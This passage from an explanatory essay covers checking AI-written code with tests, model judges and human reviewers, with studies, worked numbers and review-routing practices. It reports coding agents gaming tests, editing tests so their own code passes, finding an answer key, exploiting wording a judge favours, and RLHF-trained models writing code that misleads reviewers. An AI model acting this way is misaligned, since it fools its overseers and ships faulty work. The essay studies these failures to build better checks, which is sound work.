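If a judge has a 20% chance of approving an incorrect change, and its mistakes are independent between attempts, an author who submits the change five times has a 1 − 0.8⁵ chance, or about 67%, of getting it approved at least once. If the judge gives the change the same verdict every time, the chance stays at 20% however often the author tries.

Real judges probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the judge always accepts 10% of wrong changes and accepts each of the others one time in nine. Its false acceptance rate on a single submission is still 20%, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The table compares the three cases.

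| Submissions | Independent mistakes | Half shared | Wholly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 29% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 37% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 72% | 20% |

The team in the previous section had a judge with this false acceptance rate, and 30% of its changes were unacceptable. After one submission each, about 9% of the accepted changes were bad. If authors resubmitted every rejected change up to five times and the mistakes were independent, nearly all the good changes would get in, along with 67% of the bad ones. The share of bad changes among those accepted would rise to

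(0.3 × 0.67) / (0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7) ≈ 22%

The judge would be exactly as accurate as before on any one submission, so repeating the team's original check would not reveal the problem.

All of this assumes that the author changes nothing that affects the verdict, but in practice authors revise a change after a rejection. Resubmission serves its purpose if they fix the fault. If they change only what the judge complained about, without fixing the fault, the chance of approval may rise with each attempt and exceed even the figures for independent mistakes. Zhong and colleagues saw both effects with tests in place of a judge. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their average rate of gaming on impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

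### When training rewards approval

A judge's mistakes affect training very differently depending on whether they are random or patterned. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, and a model earns one point for each approval. If the mistakes are random, a correct program always has a better chance of earning the point than an incorrect one. The noise slows training, but writing correct code is still the best strategy.

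Now suppose the judge approves half of the programs with one particular kind of mistake. If an honest attempt at a task is correct with probability p, it earns on average

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

A program with the favoured mistake earns 0.5, which is more than an honest attempt earns when p, the model's chance of solving the task, is below 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43. The model therefore still does best by solving easy tasks, but it earns more on harder ones by making the favoured mistake. These numbers are invented. The pattern fits Gui's observation that models looked for shortcuts mainly on the hardest tasks, although those models were trying to satisfy tests.

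A defender of model judges could use the same calculation to reply that the three premises don't prove that a trained model will get worse. It will get worse only if the favoured mistake scores higher than honest work and occurs during training. A judge with few strong preferences, used on tasks that the model can usually solve, might do no damage.

Experiments show that a system can win a judge's approval without doing better work, though the clearest ones do not involve judging whether code is correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions to raise its score. One judge graded the system's written reasons for its answers. The system found wording that this judge scored highly and used it everywhere, which raised the score without improving the reasons. This broke no rule, so a search for forbidden actions would not have detected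 it.

The developers of the same judge-based approach adjusted the judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a 15-item sample, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54 software repositories. If the 15 were part of the 54 and each counted once, the judge agreed on 12 of those 15 and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. People can therefore overfit a judge to a small set of labels, much as a model can overfit its work to a judge.

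*More Convincing, Not More Correct* also reports on models trained to win a judge's approval, apparently by answering questions rather than writing programs. A larger judge from the same model family still accepted 77% of the mistakes the training had produced. A panel that required three judges from different families to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers in its best run and 65% on average. The judge still accepted 72% when told to work out the answer itself and to reject when uncertain.

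The paper's three-judge panel had approved 16.4% of ordinary incorrect programs. The two results are not directly comparable, because they come from different tasks and partly different models. But they suggest that a panel's error rate on ordinary mistakes can be a poor predictor of its error rate on mistakes that remain after training against a judge.

There is little direct evidence from experiments that train coding models on a model judge's verdicts and separately measure whether the code is correct. FrogNano's reward, for example, came only from tests. The best-known experiment on code also used tests as the reward, but it measured the effect on human reviewers.

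### An experiment with human reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training a model for approval makes its mistakes harder for people to notice. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards a model for answers that get high ratings from people or from a program that imitates them.

The researchers had no large collection of human verdicts on programs to use as a reward, so they needed a substitute. In a pilot study, reviewers usually judged a program by running two or three simple tests of their own. The researchers therefore rewarded the model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This reward predicted a reviewer's verdict almost as well as another reviewer's verdict did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

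Ten students experienced in Python then reviewed programs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had up to ten minutes for each program, could write and run tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
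|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that reviewers approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 s | 558 s |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after the training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Nine of the ten still made more mistakes on those programs. But with so few reviewers, the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

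Changes in the programs could explain the reviewers' mistakes. Incorrect programs from the trained model had more complex logic and fewer separate functions, so reviewers relied more on running tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed all four tests that a reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious errors that reviewers looked for first.

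In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique on the ICLR Blogposts site, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code behind the experiment. The training program cut off long problem descriptions in about a third of the programming tasks (the critique gives both 30% and 35%), so the model may have lacked information it needed to write a correct program. The program also limited each answer to 384 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This limit could have rewarded dense code, which is harder to review. The critics suspect that these flaws inflated the effect.

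The critics tested their suspicion on a different task from the same paper, in which a model answers questions about long stories. The original training used stories cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made other changes. The gaming disappeared, and the share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues had told them that cut-off texts and limited information were deliberate parts of a realistic design, but the paper doesn't mention either.

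This failed replication covers only one of the paper's two versions of the question-answering experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the programming experiment or any of the work with human reviewers. They would be somewhat surprised if the cut-offs explained most of the effect in programming.

The finding that the ten reviewers made more mistakes on programs from the trained model therefore still holds, whatever caused the programs to change. But the claim that ordinary training has this effect is now much weaker, because a well-run training process would show the model the whole problem.

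The researchers also trained a model that earned a reward only for passing all the tests. Its programs became correct more often and misled reviewers far less. The same cut-offs probably applied in that run. If so, they can't fully explain the difference, and the weak reward must have contributed.

The experiment shows that a reviewer's quick tests can fail in the same way as a model's training tests. A reviewer who checks the bill splitter only with 900 and 1000 cents would approve the special-cased version from the start of this section. Testing an unusual bill or reading the code would reveal the special-casing.

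### Warning signs and remedies

The clearest warning sign is that a judge's approval rate rises while that of independent experts does not. In an invented example, a team trains a coding model against a judge. At three points during training, experts label 100 randomly chosen programs without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| Point in training | Judge approves | Experts approve |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 45% |
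| Middle | 65% | 58% |
| End | 80% | 57% |

The first half of training improved the code. In the second half, the judge's approval rate rose by another 15 points, but the experts' verdicts showed no sign of improvement. Each expert figure is based on 100 programs and could be off by about 10 points, so the code may have become slightly better or worse. But if the gap between the judge's and experts' approval rates had stayed at 7 points, the experts would have approved about 73% at the end, which is well outside that margin. The team should return to the model from the middle of training and read some of the later programs that only the judge approved.

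*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that could cheat on their tests during training. The models' true performance levelled off or fell when they began cheating. A team that tracks only the reward will not see this, because the reward can keep rising.

Unusually high scores also deserve a closer look. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, runs in which the model had found the answer key all scored 100%, while runs without cheating scored between 35.3% and 88.9%, depending on the set of tasks. But a rising score is not by itself evidence of gaming. FrogNano's benchmark score rose from 49.1% to 61.5% over several rounds of training, while confirmed attempts at gaming stayed at or below 3% of runs and none succeeded.

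Several remedies make gaming harder in the first place. For tests, Zhong and colleagues compared a few of them:

- Hiding the tests reduced gaming to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could not check their work.
- Making the tests read-only kept most of that benefit for honest work. It stopped agents from editing tests, though not from writing code that recognised them.
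- A strict prompt told agents to stop and report any test that contradicted the requirement. On contest problems, it cut GPT-5's gaming from 92% to 1%. On real projects, a similar prompt cut it only from 66% to 54%.
- An option to end the task and ask for human help cut GPT-5's gaming on real projects from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

As with a judge that answers "cannot tell", a person then has to deal with the tasks that the model hands back.

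To guard against approval through repeated resubmission, the team can keep every earlier verdict with the change and send the change to a person after a second rejection. That reviewer should see what the judge objected to and how the author responded. Without this history, a change that failed four times looks the same as one that passed on the first attempt. The random sample of accepted changes that people check should include those accepted only after several attempts.

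When a judge's verdicts are used to guide training or to choose among many attempts, the final approval needs a check that was not part of that process. A second model judge is the easiest to add, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, as the three judges above did. Tests that combine features and are hidden from the coding model are less likely to repeat those mistakes, and so is a person who works out the expected result before looking at the program's output. For the bill splitter, that person could work out by hand how a few unusual bills should be split and refunded.

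Such a check stays useful only while nobody optimises against it. If the team uses the hidden tests to choose between versions of its model, those tests become part of the selection and the team needs new ones. The same applies to expert verdicts, so the team should keep some experts' labels out of training and use them only to decide whether to stop.

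## Putting tests, model judges and human reviewers together

A reviewer who works out the expected result before looking at the program is hard to mislead, but few teams can do this for every change. Most have to combine checks that take less effort with some human review. How well this works depends on the order of the checks, how the team handles disagreements between them, and whether they miss the same faults.

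### The order of work

Tests should come first for every question they can settle. They are easy to rerun and also help catch mistakes introduced by later changes. Tests can cover all of the bill splitter's arithmetic, so nobody has to judge it.

A model judge can review the change next. In the Django study, a review with the most expensive model cost about 9 cents, but the judges accepted more than half of the wrong changes. A team may get more from a judge's reasons than from its verdict. The prompt can require the judge to give an input and the expected result for each doubt. If the judge reports that the payment screen may show every diner the first share, someone can test the screen with a bill of 1000 cents. If the test fails, the author has a specific fault to fix. Otherwise, the team can set the doubt aside. A person should still check that the expected result follows from the requirement,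 or the team may turn the judge's misreading into a test.

Human reviewers then judge what is left, mainly whether the change solves the right problem, whether its design suits the project, and whether a mistake would do enough harm to justify a close reading. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviews had shifted towards concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This shift was partly a response to overload, and it is safe only if something else catches the smaller faults. In the same survey, 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time.

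When a human reviewer finds a problem, the team should turn it into a test if possible, as happened with the refund problem in the bill splitter. A test can't judge that `x` is a poor name, but the team can add a naming rule to its written conventions, which both people and models can read.

If a change needs the approval of every check and no verdict influences another, the order of the checks doesn't affect what gets merged. It does affect the total work, because each check only has to handle changes that passed the earlier ones. That is the reason for putting the checks that take the least work first and human reviewers last.

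### When to overrule a failed test

A failed test should normally stop a change, but sometimes the test is at fault. It may contradict the requirement or check for a detail nobody asked for. The requirement may have changed since someone wrote the test. The failure may also have nothing to do with the change, as when a test needs a server that is down. Running the same test on the old code often exposes that last problem.

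In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied tests written by an AI agent and called a test toxic if it passed incorrect changes and failed correct ones. Toxic tests were rare, but for a few problems they made up as much as 10% of the agent's tests. Tests newly written by a model therefore deserve less trust than tests that a project has relied on for years.

The person who owns the requirement should decide whether to overrule the test. For the bill splitter, that is the product owner if the dispute is about who pays the extra cent, and a maintainer if it is about a function's name. The code's author or a model judge can propose overruling the test by pointing to the requirement the test contradicts. Neither should have the final say, because coding agents sometimes edit tests to make their own code pass, and a judge may have misread the request the same way the author did.

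Suppose an old test expects 1000 cents to be split into 333, 333 and 334, but the product owner has since decided that the first person pays the extra cent. New code returns 334, 333 and 333, and fails the test. The owner confirms the decision, someone corrects the test in a separate change, and the new code must then pass the corrected test. If the team merged the code without correcting the test, it would keep failing and people would get used to ignoring it. No decision about who pays the extra cent could justify overruling the test if the code returned 333, 333 and 333, because the total would be a cent short.

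### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 changes pass their tests, but 300 of them are unacceptable. A model judge misses 20% of the bad changes and flags 10% of the good ones. Human reviewers miss 30% of the bad changes and reject 10% of the good ones, and each review takes 20 minutes. All these numbers are invented. For now, assume that reviewers are no more likely to miss a bad change if the judge missed it.

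The judge flags 310 changes, of which 240 are bad and 70 are good. It accepts the other 60 bad changes and 630 good ones.

| Arrangement | Bad changes merged | Good changes merged | Bad share of merged changes | Reviewer hours | Good changes turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 300 | 700 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Judge decides alone | 60 | 630 | 8.7% | 0 | 70 |
| People review everything, without the judge | 90 | 630 | 12.5% | 333 | 70 |
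| People review the 310 flagged changes and may overrule the judge | 132 | 693 | 16% | 103 | 7 |
| Judge and person must both accept | 18 | 567 | 3.1% | 230 | 133 |

When people review only the changes that the judge flagged, nobody reads the 60 bad ones it accepted. Reviewers also wrongly approve 30% of the 240 bad changes it caught. The team spends 103 hours on review and merges 63 more good changes and 72 more bad ones than if it had followed the judge. This is worse than following the judge if merging a bad change does more harm than delaying a good one.

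If both the judge and a human reviewer must accept a change, the 310 changes the judge flags go back to their authors, and people read only the 690 it accepts. These include 60 bad changes, of which people miss 18. The share of bad changes among those accepted falls to 3.1%, but the two checks also reject 133 good changes, or 19% of all the good ones. Authors can revise and resubmit those good changes, but resubmission also gives bad changes more chances to be accepted.

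Turning doubts into tests helps when people review only flagged changes. Suppose new tests correctly settle half of the 310 flagged cases, so that 120 bad changes fail and 35 good ones pass. People then read the remaining 155 and wrongly approve 36 of the 120 bad ones. The team merges 96 bad changes and about 697 good ones, so 12% of merged changes are bad. That is about the same as when people review everything, but the reading takes 52 hours instead of 333. Writing the tests would add only 26 hours, even at 10 minutes for each of the 155 settled cases.

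The assumed error rates are optimistic. The judges in the Django study accepted 59% of wrong changes on average and rejected 9% of correct ones. In the experiment on reading tests first, reviewers missed at least two-thirds of the bugs. If judges and reviewers missed bad changes at those rates, and reviewers still rejected 10% of good changes, 17% of merged changes would be bad even if both had to accept. The conditions in both studies were hard, but a team shouldn't assume that two approvals make a change safe.

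### When checks miss the same faults

The 3.1% also assumed that people would catch 70% of the bad changes the judge had missed. They may do worse, since a change that looks right to a model may also look right to a person. If people miss 60% of those changes instead of 30%, 36 bad changes get through instead of 18, and the bad share rises to

36 / (36 + 567) ≈ 6.0%

This can happen even if people still miss 30% of bad changes overall. They would miss 36 of the 60 that the judge accepted and 54 of the 240 that it flagged, or 90 out of 300. A team that measured the judge and the reviewers separately would see the same miss rates of 20% and 30% in both cases, and would not know that twice as many bad changes were getting through.

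The gain from adding a second check depends on how many of the first check's mistakes it catches. If the errors are unrelated, the 230 hours of human review stop 42 more bad changes than the judge alone, or one for every 5.5 hours. With the shared errors, they stop 24 more, or one for every 9.6 hours. If the reviewers missed all 60 bad changes that the judge had missed, they would stop no more bad changes but would still reject 63 good ones, raising the share of bad changes among those accepted from 8.7% to 9.6%.

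To measure this overlap, a team can collect changes that the judge accepted but later proved bad, mix them with good ones, and have reviewers assess them without knowing which are which. The team also needs to know why the errors coincide. If the judge and the reviewer see only the edited lines, both will miss the payment screen. If the request is ambiguous, both may accept the author's reading of it. A reviewer who reads the judge's approval first may also look less carefully, so it is safer for reviewers to write down their concerns before they see the judge's comments.

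Adding more model judges has the same limitation. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) argues that several checkers beat one when their errors are only weakly correlated, and that each extra checker adds less than the one before. Its four-agent system was 68.7% accurate on 99 code samples, compared with 65% for static analysers, which look for known patterns of faulty code. With so few samples, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 78%, so the test is weak evidence that the extra agents help.

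### Agents that review their own code

Errors are especially likely to coincide when the same agent writes and reviews the code. An agent that has misunderstood the request may repeat the mistake in its tests and its review.

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in showing that review is a problem.

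In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it, so the 47% doesn't mean that half of organisations have dropped human review. But 58% said reviewers understood the code's intent but not every detail. Another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests, in which case human review may add little to the tests.

An agent can still usefully look for its own mistakes before anyone else reviews its work. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt telling an agent to act as a hostile reviewer and assume its change is wrong until it has tried to break it from several angles. The prompt also forbids the agent to take the expected answer from what the current code returns, which it calls the most common way for a wrong change to survive review.

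Such a prompt can catch careless mistakes, but it may not correct a misunderstanding. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, point out that self-review usually judges a change under the same interpretation that produced it. They built a separate verification step and compared it with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work. They attribute their method's improvement to the verification result and the guidance it gave for revision, not just to extra computation.

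A team can apply the same idea by giving a different reviewer the original request and the change, and withholding the author's explanation until the reviewer has worked out what the code should do. Using a different model may also help, but not if the request itself is misleading.

### Tests combined with a model's score

Jain and colleagues measured how much a model's judgment can add to tests. A coding model made 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and several methods each chose one attempt per problem. One method had an AI agent write tests and preferred attempts that passed the most of them, after removing attempts that broke more of the project's existing tests than others did. Another used a model trained to predict whether an attempt was correct. It read the record of the attempt and the final change, without running anything, and its score was

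s = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to those two answers.

The combined method kept only the attempts with the highest model scores. It then ranked them by the number of tests they passed, using the model's score to break ties. The table shows the share of problems for which each method picked an attempt that passed the benchmark's own tests.

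| How the attempt was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, with no choice | 34.4% |
| Model's score alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Model's score with existing tests only | 47.4% |
| Model's score with existing and new tests | 51.0% |
| A passing attempt whenever there was one | 64.4% |

Combining tests with the model's score solved about 36 more of the 500 problems than tests alone. The two methods complemented each other because they failed for different reasons. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the agent's tests could distinguish the best correct attempts from the best incorrect ones, so many attempts tied. The model's score could break those ties, but it relied heavily on what the coding agent had written about its own work. In one incorrect attempt, the model attended most to passages where the agent claimed the fix worked.

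Hiding the agent's written thoughts from the model lowered its success rate from 42.8% to 41.4%, and hiding the whole record of the attempt lowered it to 37.6%. The record of what an agent did therefore seems to contain useful evidence, while the agent's comments about its own success add little and can mislead.

Adding tests also helped more than adding attempts. Starting from 16 attempts, adding five more raised the combined method's success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test-writing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%. But all these figures rely on the benchmark's tests to judge correctness, and those tests have known faults. The experiment also covers only choosing among attempts, so it doesn't show how often a team could safely merge the chosen one.

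*SWE-RM* (2025) reports a similar benefit in training. Using its model, which also scores attempts without running them, raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved by 3 percentage points compared with training on test-based feedback. The paper also reports that two such models could be almost equally good at picking the best attempt and still give very different results when used in training. A team should therefore test a scoring model on the task it will be used for.

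### People working with a model critic

Combining a model with a person is harder to study, because the person may read the model's comments before forming an opinion. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment at OpenAI in which they trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to comment on faults in code. Contractors created test cases with known faults by inserting subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describing each one.

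Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed code either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments. They could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did alone. The contractors sometimes did not know a particular library, and they wrote fewer comments when working alone.

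People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people who worked alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer false or trivial complaints, because the reviewers often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. In this experiment, then, people mainly filtered out the model's mistakes. But the gain from requiring both a model judge and a person to accept the code depends on the person finding problems the model missed.

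This study is now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and the code samples were short, with no surrounding project. Deliberately inserted bugs may also differ from the mistakes models make themselves. The study showed early on that a model could find more bugs than a paid reviewer while raising more false alarms.

Later studies show that a model's help can take up reviewers' time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial that Meta ran in October and November 2024, in which an AI tool proposed fixes when reviewers commented on a change. Showing reviewers these fixes made them spend 5.5% longer looking at the change, because they felt responsible for checking the fix too. The extra time disappeared when Meta showed the fixes to authors but kept them collapsed for reviewers.

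*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a study by Cihan and colleagues in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close. Some of the extra time may have gone into worthwhile fixes.

### Whether a person must review every change

Some companies have decided that people should not review code at all. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), published in February 2026, gives two of the rules at StrongDM, which builds security software: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Instead, people write specifications and scenarios, and agents write and test code until it satisfies them. Willison (2026), a blogger who had seen a demonstration, compares this to Dan Shapiro's "Dark Factory" level of AI use, in which no person looks at the code.

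The argument for this approach starts with speed. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because an experienced engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents now write code faster than engineers can read it, so a team that reads everything may lose much of the time it gained. StrongDM reserves human effort for specifying what the software should do and for correcting the system as a whole. Supporters can add that a hurried approval may achieve nothing, and that several experiments have shown people are not very good at finding bugs by reading.

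Newman and colleagues describe guidelines that instead require human review of every pull request, for security and so that a person takes responsibility. The guidelines come from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, which produces a version of the Linux operating system. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's approach reverses how we assign responsibility for what software does, and argues that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

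People also learn how their software works by reviewing its code. One of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed was reluctant to automate review fully because it was his main way of following what was happening in the product. If nobody on a team has read the code, the team may struggle to fix a serious failure that its agents can't. StrongDM's supporters could reply that agents will do the repairs, and that code need not be easy for people to follow if only agents will read it. That reply holds only if agents can maintain the code for years, which is a much stronger claim than that they can write it.

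Opponents of mandatory review mainly question whether reading code catches enough faults to justify the effort, while supporters are also concerned with who is accountable for the result. A company could make someone accountable without having them read the code, but it is hard to take responsibility for a change without some evidence that it is safe. Respondents to the LeadDev survey considered a case in which one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that 48% held the person who requested the change accountable for how it behaved, and 14% named the person who approved it.

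StrongDM's rules also don't remove the need for human judgment about correctness. If a specification says only that a bill should be split "evenly", the agents have to decide who pays any leftover cent, and a person who never looks at the results may not learn what they chose.

The dispute about cost would be easier to settle if organisations compared the faults that reach users from similar changes with and without human review. Few could do this at present. Only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organisations tracked defects that reached production.

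### Routing changes by risk

Many teams have people review only the riskier changes. Osmani suggests considering how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. A bill splitter that one person uses on holiday needs little review, but the same function in a payment system needs much more, because a lost cent on every bill adds up and other programmers will have to maintain the code.

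Kerner quotes Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, who would send any change to payment logic, access rules, database structure or shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area, regardless of who wrote it. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes ship without human review. If an engineer there ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews all of that engineer's changes until their record improves.

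Meta has published the largest account of such a system. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe how RADAR decides which changes can skip human review. Changes written by bots usually have to pass the following checks:

- Fixed rules exclude some changes altogether, including those to open-source code and to code that falls under financial reporting law.
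- A statistical model estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident. Depending on the source, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes qualify.
- A language model reads the change and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every part of it is safe, such as removing unused code. A single sign of risk sends the change to a person.

Meta also requires each set of instructions for its code-editing agent to have had no incidents and few reverts over the previous 60 days. It excludes instructions from the automatic route if their names contain words such as "test", so that agents don't change the testing system without human oversight. Approved changes from bots wait for a set time before they are merged, which gives people a last chance to reject them.

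By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people can be merged before a human reviews them. The later review is waived for changes that pass stricter checks.

RADAR reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. However, Meta selected these changes because they were low-risk, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them.

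An example in the paper shows how strong this selection can be. By flagging 10% of changes, the risk model might catch 60% of those that cause incidents. If r is the average incident rate, then

rate among flagged changes = 0.6r / 0.1 = 6r

rate among the others = 0.4r / 0.9 ≈ 0.44r

Before any review, the flagged changes would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the others. RADAR's limits are much stricter, so the difference could be even larger. The low incident rate therefore supports Meta's choice of which changes to automate, but doesn't show that its language model reviews code as well as a person.

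Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. Domain experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that human review would have caught none of them, but they made that judgment in hindsight. The paper also claims that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by over 330%, which is impossible as stated, because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

Routing creates a new kind of mistake, in which a risky change is sent to a less thorough review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends adding a stage that reviews the routing decisions themselves. The number of changed lines is a poor guide to risk, since a two-line edit to the bill splitter affects every screen that uses the shares.

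### Auditing approved changes

A team can have people examine a random sample of approved changes to find out what bad changes the automatic route approves. In the worked example, the judge accepted 690 changes, of which 60 were bad. A random sample of 100 would contain about 9 bad changes, and ordinary reviews of the sample would take 33 hours.

The reviewers' raw verdicts would overstate the share of bad changes, though. They would catch about 6 of the bad changes but also object to about 9 of the 91 good ones, so the team might report that 15% of approved changes were bad when the true share was 8.7%. It should therefore settle each objection with a test or a second reviewer. That would leave about 6 confirmed faults, still an undercount because the reviewers missed some. If they shared the judge's errors and caught only 40% of the bad changes it had missed, they would find only 3 or 4.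 Auditors should therefore spend longer on each change than reviewers normally do.

A small audit can easily find nothing. If each sampled change has a 6.1% chance of revealing a fault, the chance that a sample of 20 reveals none is

(1 − 0.061)^20 ≈ 28%

A team that checked 20 changes and found no faults would have little reason to relax its rules.

Besides the random sample, the team can ask a second model to look for suspicious changes among those already approved. McAleese and colleagues tried this on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem and people reviewed the answer again with its comments, they found a serious problem in 24% of cases. When people did a second review without the comments, they gave similarly poor ratings in only 6% of cases. Most of these tasks did not involve code, and the comments may have persuaded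 some people to be too harsh, but the difference suggests that a model can make an audit more productive.

The team still needs the random sample as well as the targeted one. The targeted sample finds some of the faults, but its fault rate is a poor guide to the rate in the other changes because the model chose which changes to include. The random sample lets the team estimate the fault rate across everything it approved, including faults of a kind that neither model looks for.

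When an audit finds a fault, the team should add a test for it and search for the same fault in other changes that were reviewed the same way. If audits keep finding faults in one type of change, such as edits to functions that handle money, people should review all changes of that type until audits find fewer faults.
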